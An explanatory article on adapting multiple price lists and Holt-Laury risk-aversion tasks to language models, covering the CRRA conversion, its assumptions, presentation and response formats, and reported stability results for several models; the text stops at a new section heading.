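# Adapting multiple price lists and Holt-Laury tasks to language models

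## How a price list turns choices into a measure of risk aversion

A multiple price list is a table of paired choices that experimental economists use to measure a person's attitude to risk. Each row offers a safe option, with a narrow spread of payoffs or a single certain payoff, and a risky option, with a wide spread. One feature changes by a small step from each row to the next, always in the same direction, so that one option becomes steadily more attractive relative to the other. A consistent chooser therefore switches from one option to the other at most once. The experimenter infers from this switching point how much the person will give up to avoid uncertainty.

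In the best-known price list, from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) had subjects choose one lottery from each of ten pairs and inferred a coefficient of risk aversion from their choices. Drichoutis and Lusk (2012), in *What Can Multiple Price Lists Really Tell Us about Risk Preferences?*, trace the format to a 1969 psychology experiment. They count more than 1,800 citations of Holt and Laury's version by 2012. It became popular largely because it is quick to run and easy to explain.

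Researchers have recently begun giving such lists to language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots and AI agents. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) adapted price lists to compare the risk attitudes of nine models, because people now hand these systems decisions with uncertain outcomes. The difficulties of adapting the lists are easier to see once the original version is familiar.

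### The ten Holt-Laury rows

In every row, the safe option pays either $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky option pays either $3.85 or $0.10. Both options have the same chance of paying their higher amount, and that chance rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last.

| Row | Safe option | Risky option | Expected value, safe | Expected value, risky | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% $2.00, 90% $1.60 | 10% $3.85, 90% $0.10 | 1.64 | 0.475 | 1.17 |
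| 2 | 20% $2.00, 80% $1.60 | 20% $3.85, 80% $0.10 | 1.68 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 30% $2.00, 70% $1.60 | 30% $3.85, 70% $0.10 | 1.72 | 1.225 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 40% $2.00, 60% $1.60 | 40% $3.85, 60% $0.10 | 1.76 | 1.60 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 50% $2.00, 50% $1.60 | 50% $3.85, 50% $0.10 | 1.80 | 1.975 | −0.18 |
| 6 | 60% $2.00, 40% $1.60 | 60% $3.85, 40% $0.10 | 1.84 | 2.35 | −0.51 |
| 7 | 70% $2.00, 30% $1.60 | 70% $3.85, 30% $0.10 | 1.88 | 2.725 | −0.85 |
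| 8 | 80% $2.00, 20% $1.60 | 80% $3.85, 20% $0.10 | 1.92 | 3.10 | −1.18 |
| 9 | 90% $2.00, 10% $1.60 | 90% $3.85, 10% $0.10 | 1.96 | 3.475 | −1.52 |
| 10 | 100% $2.00 | 100% $3.85 | 2.00 | 3.85 | −1.85 |

The subjects never saw the last three columns. Holt and Laury explained the probabilities as throws of a ten-sided die and left any arithmetic to the 212 subjects, most of them university students. After a subject had answered all ten rows, the experimenters drew one row at random, played out the lottery the subject had chosen there, and paid the result in cash. Because any row could determine the payment, the subject had a reason to answer each one honestly.

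The expected value of a lottery is its average payoff, the sum of each amount multiplied by its probability. In row 4, the expected value is 0.4 × 2.00 + 0.6 × 1.60 = 1.76 dollars for the safe option and 0.4 × 3.85 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 1.60 dollars for the risky one. In row 5, the risky option has the higher expected value, with 0.5 × 3.85 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 1.975 dollars compared with 0.5 × 2.00 + 0.5 × 1.60 = 1.80 dollars for the safe one. A risk-neutral chooser, who cares only about the average payoff, takes the safe option in rows 1 to 4 and the risky option from row 5 on. Relative to this benchmark of four safe choices, more safe choices indicate risk aversion and fewer indicate a taste for risk.

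Row 10 offers a choice between $2.00 and $3.85, both certain, so anyone who prefers more money to less takes the $3.85. A row like this, in which one option is better whatever the subject's attitude to risk, is a dominance row. Experimenters use it to check that the subject has understood the task. In all of Holt and Laury's sessions, only two people failed it, both when the money was hypothetical, and one of them chose $40 over $77. But Drichoutis and Lusk (2016), in the journal version of *What Can Multiple Price Lists Really Tell Us about Risk Preferences?*, excluded 16 of their 100 subjects for failing it.

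### From the number of safe choices to a coefficient

Counting safe choices ranks people but gives no quantity that carries over to other lotteries. For that economists turn to expected utility theory. It replaces each payoff x with a utility u(x), the subjective worth of that payoff to the chooser, and values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of those utilities:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

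The chooser takes the lottery with the higher EU. If u is linear, this is the same as choosing the higher expected value. If u flattens as x grows, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so the gain from $2.00 to $3.85 weighs less against the loss from $1.60 to $0.10 than it would in dollar terms. Such a chooser keeps choosing the safe option past row 4.

To get a single number out of this, the analyst has to pick a formula for u. The usual pick is the function with constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA:

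u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r), and u(x) = ln x when r = 1.

The parameter r is the coefficient of constant relative risk aversion (CRRA). The chooser is risk neutral when r = 0, where u(x) = x, risk averse when r is positive, and risk seeking when r is negative. Relative risk aversion is called constant here because its standard measure, −x·u″(x)/u′(x), equals r at every payoff. Dividing by 1 − r keeps utility rising with money when r is above 1. At r = 1 the divisor is zero, so the function is defined as u(x) = ln(x) instead.

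Each row now yields a cutoff, the value of r at which a chooser would be indifferent between its two options. For row 5 the condition is

½u(2.00) + ½u(1.60) = ½u(3.85) + ½u(0.10).

The halves cancel, and so does the divisor 1 − r, which leaves

2.00^(1−r) + 1.60^(1−r) = 3.85^(1−r) + 0.10^(1−r).

No rearrangement isolates r, so one tries values. At r = 0 the left side is 3.60 and the right side 3.95, and the risky option wins. At r = 0.14 the sides are 3.313 and 3.326, and the risky option still wins by a hair. At r = 0.15 they are 3.294 and 3.286, and the safe option has moved ahead. The crossing lies at about 0.146, which Holt and Laury print as 0.15 and Drichoutis and Lusk as 0.14. (The equation also balances at r = 1, where every power equals 1, but only because the divisor has gone. With the logarithm that belongs to that case the safe option wins row 5 easily, and anyone who hands the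 problem to a computer should rule the false solution out.)

The same calculation for row 4 gives the lower bound, which is −0.15 in the published table. A person who takes the safe option in row 4 and the risky one in row 5 therefore has an r between −0.15 and 0.15. Repeating this for each row produces the conversion table that most users of the task rely on. The last column shows how Holt and Laury's subjects were distributed across the ranges of r when they played for the small cash amounts printed above.

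| Safe choices | Interval of r | Holt and Laury's label | Share of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | below −0.95 | highly risk loving | 1% |
| 2 | −0.95 to −0.49 | very risk loving | 1% |
| 3 | −0.49 to −0.15 | risk loving | 6% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | risk neutral | 26% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | slightly risk averse | 26% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | risk averse | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | very risk averse | 13% |
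| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | highly risk averse | 3% |
| 9–10 | above 1.37 | stay in bed | 1% |

Square-root utility, u(x) = √x up to a constant factor, has r = 0.5 and produces six safe choices; logarithmic utility has r = 1 and produces eight. Holt and Laury chose their payoffs so that one interval of r would be centered near zero and another near 0.5, a value reported in earlier studies of auctions. About two-thirds of their subjects made more than four safe choices, so the typical subject was mildly to moderately risk averse even with less than four dollars at stake.

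The bottom line of the published table groups nine and ten safe choices together. Nine safe choices imply an r above 1.37. A person who makes ten also chose $2.00 over $3.85 in the dominance row, and no value of r can produce that choice. An analyst who converts answers mechanically will therefore record a subject who misread the task, or who ticked the first column all the way down, as extremely cautious.

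The measure is also coarse. Two people with coefficients of 0.16 and 0.40 give identical answers in all ten rows, and the two outermost categories have no outer bound.

### A fixed lottery against a rising certain amount

The second common form of price list compares a fixed lottery with a guaranteed amount that increases from row to row. Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, describe the textbook case, in which a fair coin pays nothing or one dollar and the guaranteed amount rises from almost zero to almost one dollar. The subject prefers the coin at first, then switches to the guaranteed amount once it is large enough. The certainty equivalent is the amount the subject values exactly as much as the lottery, and it lies between the guaranteed amounts in the two neighbouring rows where the subject switches.

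Mikaelson and colleagues gave language models a list of this kind. The lottery pays 20 tokens (a made-up game currency) with probability 50% and nothing otherwise, for an expected value of 10, and the certain amount runs from 5 to 15 tokens in eleven rows. Write c for the certainty equivalent. Under the CRRA function the indifference condition is c^(1−r) = ½ × 20^(1−r), because the zero payoff contributes nothing, and here the equation does solve:

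r = 1 − ln 2 / ln(20/c).

A certainty equivalent of 10 tokens gives r = 0. A chooser who turns down 7 certain tokens for the lottery but accepts 8 has an r between 0.24 and 0.34. Mikaelson and colleagues report a risk premium instead of r. This is roughly the gap between the expected value and the certainty equivalent, scaled by the spread of the bet. The scaling lets them compare gambles over dollars, tokens and computer processors.

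A late switch indicates risk aversion on the Holt-Laury list, but on a certainty-equivalent list where the certain amount rises, an early switch does, because the subject has accepted a small certain amount. Differences in notation can also cause misreadings. Echenique and Prasad write utility as x^σ and call σ the coefficient of relative risk aversion, although σ corresponds to 1 − r and falls as risk aversion rises.

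The payoffs limit what such a list can measure. With certain amounts of 5 to 15 tokens, it can place r only between about 0.5 and −1.4, and anyone outside that range never switches. A lottery that can pay zero also cannot measure coefficients of 1 and above, because the utility of zero is then minus infinity and any certain amount, however small, beats the gamble. None of the eleven rows is a dominance row, because someone could reasonably prefer 5 certain tokens to a coin flip for 20, or prefer the flip to 15 certain tokens. A twelfth row with 20 or more certain tokens would test whether respondents choose a dominant option.

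Csermely and Rabas (2017), in *How to reveal people's preferences*, sorted price-list methods into nine types, according to whether each row compares a certain payoff with a lottery or two lotteries with each other, and which payoff or probability changes down the list. They calibrated all nine so that a switch in a given row implied the same interval of r, and gave several to the same people. In theory, the methods should have produced the same results, but the results differed. Holt and Laury had already concluded from earlier comparisons of methods that anyone comparing two groups should measure both with the same instrument. This also applies to comparing a language model with people or with another model.

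### What the conversion takes for granted

The risk-aversion coefficient is inferred from the observed switching point, and that inference holds only if several assumptions about the chooser are true.

The chooser must switch from safe to risky only once, because no single value of r can produce answers that switch back. A minority of human subjects do switch back, and Holt and Laury dealt with this by counting safe choices instead of locating the switch, since even these subjects' answers mostly fell into a block of safe choices followed by a block of risky ones.

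The ten answers must also reflect a stable preference, the same in row 3 as in row 8 and the same tomorrow. The evidence for this in humans is fairly good. Holt and Laury repeated the small-stakes list at the end of their sessions, after many subjects had played for far larger sums, and the average barely moved, from 5.2 safe choices to 5.3 in the largest group. It is less certain that people treat each row as a separate question. In *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland found that online workers chose a risky lottery over a certain payment significantly more often when the choice was part of a list than when it was presented alone.

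The chooser must read the probabilities correctly, taking "3/10" to mean three times in ten. The dominance row only partly tests this, because a person can recognise a certain $3.85 and still misunderstand a 40% chance.

Even a chooser who reads the probabilities correctly may not weight them in proportion. Drichoutis and Lusk make this their main objection to the Holt-Laury list. Suppose the chooser acts on a decision weight w(p) in place of the probability p. The safe option then wins whenever

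w(p) / (1 − w(p)) < [u(1.60) − u(0.10)] / [u(3.85) − u(2.00)].

The left side depends only on the weighting of probabilities and the right side only on utility, so we cannot tell from a switching point which of the two was responsible. For a person with linear utility, u(x) = x, the right side is 1.50/1.85, or about 0.81. Without any weighting, the left side in row 5 is 1, and the person switches there. Suppose the person instead weights probabilities by a standard formula, w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1−p)^γ]^(1/γ), with γ = 0.6, a typical estimate for humans. The weight on a 50% chance falls to about 0.42, the left side drops to 0.71, and the person does not switch until row 6. The conversion table then gives an r between 0.15 and 0.41, even though the person's utility function has no curvature.

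Drichoutis and Lusk add that the list is poorly suited to resolving this confusion because it contains eleven probabilities, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, but only four amounts of money. They propose a list that fixes every probability at 50% and varies the payoffs instead, using 22 amounts chosen so that each switching row implies the same interval of r as in the original. Csermely and Rabas later found that this design gave the most consistent answers on repetition and the best predictions of investment choices. However, under some theories of weighting, neither this design nor a certainty-equivalent list built on a coin flip removes the problem. For example, the chooser just described, with straight utility and γ = 0.6, would value a 50% chance of 20 tokens at 8.3 tokens, which converts to an r of about 0.21.

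Finally, the CRRA formula predicts that multiplying all four payoffs by the same constant k should not change the number of safe choices, because the factor k^(1−r) appears on both sides of every indifference condition and cancels. A person should therefore make the same number of safe choices whether the list pays in dollars or in hundreds of dollars. Holt and Laury tested this prediction with people, and it failed when the larger payoffs were real. A coefficient estimated from one list therefore strictly applies only to payoffs of that size.

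Even if all of these assumptions hold, it is still unclear what r describes. The CRRA approach defines risk aversion as the flattening of the utility function. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) prefer to separate the two in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*. On their account, a person may value each extra dollar equally and still dislike gambles because they give the worst outcome more weight than the best. Clatterbuck and colleagues regard that dislike as the actual risk attitude. A price list gives one number for both this dislike and the flattening of utility. Mikaelson and colleagues make the same point about the lists, noting that someone who takes a small certain sum may want certainty or may have no use for a large sum.

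### Where a language model strains these assumptions

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because it draws each small unit of text, called a token (unrelated to the game currency), at random from a probability distribution. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) explains how this works when the model must reply with a single letter, A or B. The network computes a score for every possible token, and the odds of A over B are exp[(score of A − score of B)/τ], where τ, the temperature, is a setting that controls how random the draw is. Equal scores give an even split. If A's score is one point higher, the model picks A in 73% of draws at a temperature of 1 and in 88% at a temperature of 0.5. One pass through a price list is one draw per row, so the switching point depends partly on chance. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore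 put each row to a model 50 times. The results of such an experiment are naturally recorded as a choice curve, which shows the share of safe choices in each row, and the assumption of a single clean switch has to be restated in terms of that curve.

There is another reason to doubt the assumption of a stable preference. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios. Every model was risk averse on average, but moving an option to a different place in the menu could change the value the model attached to it. These shifts changed the model's choices only when it was close to indifferent. This is a problem for price lists because the switching point is by construction the row where the chooser is closest to indifference.

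Holt and Laury's random draw for payment gave subjects a reason to choose the options they actually preferred. A language model that "wins" $3.85 receives nothing and has nothing to spend it on, so any price list with dollar payoffs is hypothetical for it. Even in people, hypothetical and real payoffs gave different results when the sums were large.

Finally, the model may have seen the task during training. The ten rows have been in print since 2002, along with the conversion table and the explanation that four safe choices mean risk neutrality. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of what models know about real-world statistics, acknowledges in its appendix that models may have seen its exact questions during training. It describes a check that compares how settled a model's answers are with how well they score, and the check found no evidence of memorised answers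 in the two models examined. The check has no direct equivalent for a price list, because only the dominance row has a right answer to score, and recalled answers would look like an ordinary textbook pattern of choices.

An experimenter can at least avoid the published numbers. Multiplying every payoff by seven gives a safe option of $14.00 or $11.20 and a risky option of $26.95 or $0.70, and under constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) every cutoff in the table stays the same. If the model then makes a different number of safe choices, it may have been repeating memorized answers to the original list, or its choices may not follow the CRRA formula, and this comparison alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

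## Showing the whole list or asking one row at a time

A person who fills in a price list on paper sees every row at once and can look back at earlier rows before answering the next one. With a language model, the experimenter decides how much of the list the model sees when it chooses. Joint presentation puts all the rows in one prompt, and the model answers each one. Separate presentation gives each row its own prompt in a fresh context, so the model can't see the other rows or its answers to them. The experimenter can also leave out the rows and ask the model directly where it would switch. These formats can produce different switching points for the same lottery, and they differ in how much inconsistency they reveal.

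### What each format measures

When a language model answers the whole list in one reply, each answer it writes becomes input for the next. Its answer to row 6 therefore depends on its answers to rows 1 to 5 as well as on the payoffs in row 6. Suppose the certain amount rises down the list, and the model takes the lottery in the first five rows and the certain amount in the sixth. It can then complete the pattern by taking the certain amount in every remaining row, without weighing the payoffs in those rows. A joint list measures how the model divides a visible range between two options, so a single switch is weak evidence that the model would make the same choice in row 9 if it saw that row alone.

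Joint presentation needs only one call for each pass through the list, but the eleven answers in a pass are not independent. If chance moves the switch down by one row, the later answers follow it. An analyst with 50 passes should therefore calculate the precision of the estimate from 50 observations of the switching point, not from 550 answers.

Asking one row at a time measures what the model chooses when that row is the only question. Mikaelson and colleagues do this in most of their experiments because the model then cannot use the range of certain amounts as a reference point or make its answers consistent by comparing rows. An analyst can also work with the individual choices without first locating a switch point. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which gives models price lists about environmental causes, treats each row as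 a menu of two options and fits a utility function to the choices.

The drawbacks of asking one row at a time are that it takes more calls and the model cannot compare rows. A model that sees only "9 tokens or the lottery" has no neighbouring row offering 10 tokens to compare it with. The wording also needs care, because a prompt with only one row can still reveal that a list exists. The prompt that Mikaelson and colleagues used for their dollar gambles first mentions "a set of sure options" to be compared one by one, then gives a single amount, so the model knows that there are other rows but not their range.

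A direct question yields a stated valuation rather than a choice. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) used two wordings for purchases that carry over easily to lotteries. One prompt asked for the most a user would pay for an item. The other named two offers and asked how much the price of the second would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. The answers to the two prompts should agree. If item x is worth $50 and costs $40, and item y is worth $70 and costs $65, then x leaves a surplus of $10 and y a surplus of $5, so y would have to become $5 cheaper. The models' judgments were not consistent with each other. For a price list, the equivalent check is to ask for the certain amount that is worth as much as the lottery, then offer a choice between the lottery and slightly more than that amount in a fresh context. If the model names 8 tokens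 but then chooses the lottery over 9, the amount it named is not its switching point.

A single number also makes it impossible to observe multiple switching, as does a list that permits only one switch. Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion*, gave 72 people a Holt-Laury list with this restriction, so every subject produced a usable switching point, and 69.4% made at least five safe choices. The same people then answered six pairs of questions designed so that anyone who maximises expected utility would give the same pattern of answers in all six, but only two of the 72 did. The restricted list did not reveal this inconsistency, though the second task does not show how many subjects would have switched back on an unrestricted list.

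In an intermediate format, the model answers one row at a time but sees its previous answers. It cannot see later rows, but it can keep its choices consistent with earlier ones. An early answer made by chance can then influence all the later ones.

The figures in the table are for 50 readings of an eleven-row list with the options in one order. Collecting 50 readings in each order doubles every figure.

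| Format | What one call returns | Multiple switching | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint presentation | Eleven linked answers | Visible, but the model can avoid it by aligning its answers | 50 |
| Separate presentation | One independent answer | Visible across calls, mixed with random sampling | 550 |
| One row at a time with earlier answers in view | One answer that depends on the earlier ones | Visible, but the model can avoid it | 550 |
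| Direct question | One switching point | Impossible to observe | 50 |

### The same choice in different formats: evidence from people

Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2006), in *Elicitation using multiple price list formats*, found that people's measured risk attitudes depended on the procedure, the group of subjects and the format of the table. People were still generally risk averse across these changes, so the direction of a risk attitude was easier to establish than the size of its coefficient. They also concluded that experimenters can control for framing effects with a design that allows for them.

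Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2019) compared a choice inside a list with the same choice on its own and found more risk taking inside the list. This may be because seeing the other rows changes what people prefer, or because the random draw for payment, which applies only when there are several rows, changes their answers but not their preferences.

In *Separated decisions*, Brown and Healy (2018) designed an experiment that distinguishes the two. Their list had 20 rows. The safe option was always a 50% chance of $10 and a 50% chance of $5. The risky option paid $15 or nothing, and the chance of winning the $15 rose from 5% in row 1 to 100% in row 20. A risk-neutral person is indifferent in row 10. They compared choices in row 14, where the risky option has an expected value of $10.50 and the safe option $7.50. Some subjects knew that their payment would depend on one row drawn at random,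 and others knew that it would depend only on row 14.

| What subjects saw | Row that paid | Risky choices in row 14 | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 rows in a list | One at random | 51.7% | 60 |
| All 20 rows in a list | Row 14 | 70.0% | 60 |
| 20 separate screens in random order | One at random | 59.0% | 61 |
| 20 separate screens in random order | Row 14 | 55.6% | 63 |
| Row 14 alone | Row 14 | 55.7% | 61 |

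The payment rule changed people's answers when the rows appeared together in a list (p = 0.04), but made no detectable difference when each row appeared on a separate screen (p = 0.70). Brown and Healy suggest that a list leads people to treat the rows as one large decision and choose a pattern of answers, instead of considering each question separately.

Language models aren't paid for any row, so the effect of the payment rule has no direct counterpart for them. The more useful comparison is between the three groups that could be paid only for row 14. In that row, 70% of people who saw the whole list chose the risky option, compared with about 56% of those who saw the rows on separate screens or saw row 14 alone. Freeman and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference between the list and row 14 alone has a p-value of 0.11, or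 0.07 after adjusting for gender and personality, and Brown and Healy did not choose their sample size to test it.

The formats differed much more in the number of people who switched back. With random payment, 5% of subjects moved from the risky option back to the safe one at least once in the list, compared with 33% on separate screens. Brown and Healy argue against the earlier view that such results are a reason to avoid separate screens. They reason that subjects had no incentive to misreport their preferences on separate screens, so the preferences themselves must have been inconsistent, and the orderly answers in the list do not show otherwise. Orderly answers to a joint list do not prove that a language model has orderly preferences either, but when a model switches back across separate answers, the cause may be random sampling alone rather than inconsistent preferences.

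Separate presentation is also stricter with a model than with a person. Brown and Healy's subjects could remember the previous screens, so the experimenters would have needed a new group of subjects for each of the 20 rows to get answers that weren't influenced by other rows. An experimenter can do the equivalent with a language model by starting a new context for each row.

### The stability study of Mikaelson and colleagues

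Mikaelson and colleagues measured how presentation affects language models as part of a wider study of stability, meaning that a risk attitude stays the same when irrelevant details change. Every version used the eleven-row list described earlier, which offers a coin flip for 20 tokens against 5 to 15 certain tokens. The basic prompt tells the model that it is playing a choice game, must choose one option, and must first assess internally which option is better for it. The researchers collected 50 answers per row, fitted an S-shaped curve to how often the model chose the certain tokens, and took the point where the curve crossed 50% as the certainty equivalent.

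They varied six features of the task:

- the response format, which was multiple choice, JSON (a standard structured data format) or free-form text;
- the order of the two options;
- the presentation, joint or separate;
- whether the prompt asked for written reasoning before the answer;
- the wording, in 37 structural variants with the same information, such as "5 in 10 times" for 50%, a table in place of plain lines, or instructions in the style of a legal document;
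- added context, in 31 semantic variants that include the unchanged prompt. The others add a sentence, for example that it is a Tuesday or that a poker group will see the answer.

The researchers tested two groups of models, all at a temperature of 1.0. The first group was fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in up to three sizes. For these models, the researchers varied only the first four features. If they ran every combination, there would have been 24 versions of the task and 7,200 calls per model, counting a joint list as one call. Of those calls, 6,600 would have been for separate rows. The second group was GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For this group, the researchers varied every feature except written reasoning, because several of the models don't let users turn reasoning off.

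The study reports two measures, both in tokens. Sampling stability is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when the prompt stays the same. Perturbation stability is the largest difference in the certainty equivalent between settings of one feature. For the wording and context variants, the study uses only the most similar 80% of results to calculate this difference, which limits the effect of outliers. For both measures, a larger number means a less stable model.

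#### Older models

The early OpenAI models were closer to risk neutral when shown all the rows together than when shown each row separately. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that a joint list makes it easier to calculate the expected value and compare it with the certain amounts, much as written reasoning does.

A model that switches halfway down any list it sees would look risk neutral here without calculating anything, because the middle of the list, 10 tokens, is also the expected value of the lottery. Separate presentation removes that cue, because the model cannot see where the middle is. A joint list from 8 to 18 tokens would distinguish the two strategies, because a model that calculates expected values would still switch near 10, while a model that goes by the middle of the list would switch near 13.

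#### Frontier models

Three of the four frontier models gave the same certainty equivalent in both presentations.

| Model | Joint or separate | Response format | Wording | Added context | Same prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.459 | 0.431 | 0.860 | 0.907 | 0.312 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0.185 | 0 | 0 | 0.030 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.022 | 0 | 0 | 0.034 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

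Claude Opus 5 has the largest spread on every measure in the study, although the text describes it as substantially more stable than the other models. Presentation moved its certainty equivalent by 1.459 tokens, more than any other feature did, including the order of the options (0.950).

A shift of that size can change how a model is classified. If the higher of the two certainty equivalents were 10 tokens, the lower would be 8.54. The model's CRRA coefficient would then be 0 in one presentation ("risk neutral" in Holt and Laury's classification) and about 0.19 in the other ("slightly risk averse").

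The zeros for the other three models show that presentation did not push them across a row, but they do not rule out smaller effects. If a model gives the same answer all 50 times in every row, its certainty equivalent changes only when all 50 answers in a row switch to the other option. Because the rows are one token apart, a smaller change in the model's valuation can go undetected. For GPT-5.6 Sol on the same range of amounts, Mikaelson and colleagues report a certainty equivalent of 9.50 with an interval from 9.02 to 9.98, which covers almost the whole gap between two rows. The zeros also come from only one lottery at one level of stakes.

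#### Ratings react more strongly than choices

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) suggests why the effect of presentation might depend on what the experimenter asks for. Marks and Vollberg had models rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. The models rated the sums in separate prompts, one at a time with their earlier ratings in view, or all together. Marks and Vollberg then fitted a curve in which the rating is proportional to the amount raised to a power ρ. When ρ is 1, a sum ten times as large gets a rating ten times as large.

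For GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, the two models tested in every condition, the exponent ρ was roughly 0.16 to 0.20 when each sum was rated in a separate prompt. At 0.2, a tenfold increase in the sum raises the rating by a factor of only 1.6. The exponent rose to between 0.34 and 0.56 when the models could see their earlier ratings, and to between 0.87 and 0.98 when they rated all the sums together. The 0.34 to 0.56 figures are averages across simulated participants who differed widely. Some gave ratings almost proportional to the sums, while others gave nearly the same rating to every gain, as one would expect if early answers shape later ones.

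The same models also chose between a 50:50 gamble and a certain amount, and here the effect was much smaller. One measure, the weight on losses relative to gains (1 when they count equally), stayed between 1.005 and 1.04 for GPT-5-nano and between 1.07 and 1.28 for Kimi K2.5. Marks and Vollberg had expected choices to resemble joint ratings more than isolated ones, because every choice already puts two options side by side. A row of a price list does this even when the model sees it alone. A direct question about the value of a lottery does not, so the answer may depend more on the rest of the prompt. The result for Claude Opus 5 shows that the comparison within a row does not prevent this dependence in every model.

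### Letter, structured output or free text

The experimenter must also decide what form the answer takes. A single letter is the easiest to collect and leaves little room for misreading. If the provider discloses the scores behind the model's next word, the experimenter can also calculate the odds of A over B from one call, using the formula given earlier from Buchanan and Foster, instead of drawing 50 samples. This works only if the model answers immediately. If it reasons first, the scores depend on the particular reasoning it wrote, and the experimenter has to go back to drawing repeated samples.

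Structured output, such as a JSON record, is most useful when the whole list is shown at once, because a program then has to match each answer to its row. Putting an explanation field before the choice field amounts to asking the model to reason in writing before it chooses.

Free text lets a model say that it is indifferent or that the answer depends on something, but then someone has to interpret the reply. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas, offered "Equal" and "Depends" alongside the two actions and used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify the replies. The study excluded undecided answers when ranking the model's preferences and reported their frequency separately. On a price list, excluding them would remove data the estimate needs, because a model is most likely to say it is indifferent near its switching point. An experimenter who allows such answers should plot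 their share in each row next to the choice curve.

Mikaelson and colleagues found that changing the response format shifted Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 0.431 tokens, compared with 1.459 for changing the presentation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the response format was the only feature that shifted the certainty equivalent at all. *PriceBench* (2026) tests models as booking agents choosing between offers. It started with prose descriptions and single-letter answers, then showed six models the offers as JSON records or asked them to reason in free text first. These changes affected how sharply the models chose and the dollar values inferred from their choices, but no model reversed its leaning between price and quality. On a price list, a change in sharpness would make the choice curve steeper or flatter.

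Older models could be more sensitive to how a choice was presented. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to divide 100 points between two assets at varying prices. Its decisions became significantly less consistent when it had to pick from eleven ready-made divisions instead of naming its own. More recent models have given steadier answers to isolated questions. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, tested preferences between earlier and later payments with single questions and found that the result changed little across 36 variants of the prompt. They also publish a reliability score next to each preference score, so readers can see whether the choices were coherent enough to support it. A price-list study can do the same by publishing the choice curve with the coefficient.

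### A default, and the case for a second format

Asking one row at a time is the better default. Each row should have a fresh context, a prompt that does not mention other rows, and a single-letter answer, and each option should appear first equally often. Fifty answers per row give a standard error of about seven percentage points where the model is evenly split, and less elsewhere. This format prevents the model from seeing the range of the list and leaves inconsistent answers visible, which the other formats do not do reliably. Asking a direct question beforehand takes little compute and helps find roughly where the rows should lie.

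A joint run of the same list is worth adding because it requires few extra calls. With eleven rows and 50 readings, the total rises from 550 to 600. The wording, response format and reasoning setting should stay the same so that only the presentation differs. If the two certainty equivalents are within one row of each other, the study can use the separate result as its estimate and report the difference beside it. If they are further apart, as they were for Claude Opus 5, the study should report a coefficient for each format, because a single coefficient would reflect the questionnaire as well as the model.

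The second run also helps predict how a model will behave in use. An agent that accepts or declines offers as they arrive has a task similar to answering separate rows, while comparing a page of quotations is more like answering a joint list. When the two formats give different estimates, the one from the format closer to the agent's task is the one to use for prediction.

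## Whose money is at stake, and what to do with refusals

Price list instructions for human subjects normally specify who will receive the money and how the experimenter will calculate the payment. A language model receives no money, so the prompt writer has to decide what to replace these instructions with. The model may also recognise the experiment from its training data or refuse to answer some rows. Any of these factors can move the switching point even if the lottery stays the same.

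### What the missing payment changes

People can respond differently to real and hypothetical payoffs, and models receive no payment. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, leaves open whether a model still experiences the task as real.

Some researchers keep the payment rule in the prompt anyway. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twelve published experiments, of which four described a hypothetical payment, six did not, and two did so only for some tasks. In the paper's own experiment, four models divided 100 points between two accounts in each of 25 rounds, and the prompt stated that one randomly drawn round would count for payment. Removing this statement had no substantial effect on how consistent the choices were. It could still have changed how cautious they were, because a model can be equally consistent at a different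 level of caution.

Wang and colleagues argue that experimenters pay participants to discourage untruthful answers, and that a model with no utility function of its own has little reason to answer untruthfully. If they are right, a model's answers should be nearly as truthful without payment. But a model still has no use for the money, so the prompt has to give it a reason to care about the amounts.

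The usual human wording doesn't settle whose money is at stake. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) kept the original promise of tickets for a $30 lottery, which had no consequence for the models, and left suitable incentives to future research. A sentence about pay may also prompt a model to imitate a human participant. *Artificial Effort* (2026) separates the effect of pay from that of imitation by crossing an offer of pay with a request to simulate human behaviour, and adds a control prompt with neither. A price-list study could use the same design.

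The size of the amounts can affect a model's choices even when nobody receives the money. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that rescaling a game's hypothetical payoffs shifted models' cooperation by more than large changes in real money typically shift people's behaviour. The five models moved in different and often opposite directions, which is evidence against the simplest explanation, that they had learned the human response to stakes from text.

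### Choosing for itself, for a person or for another AI

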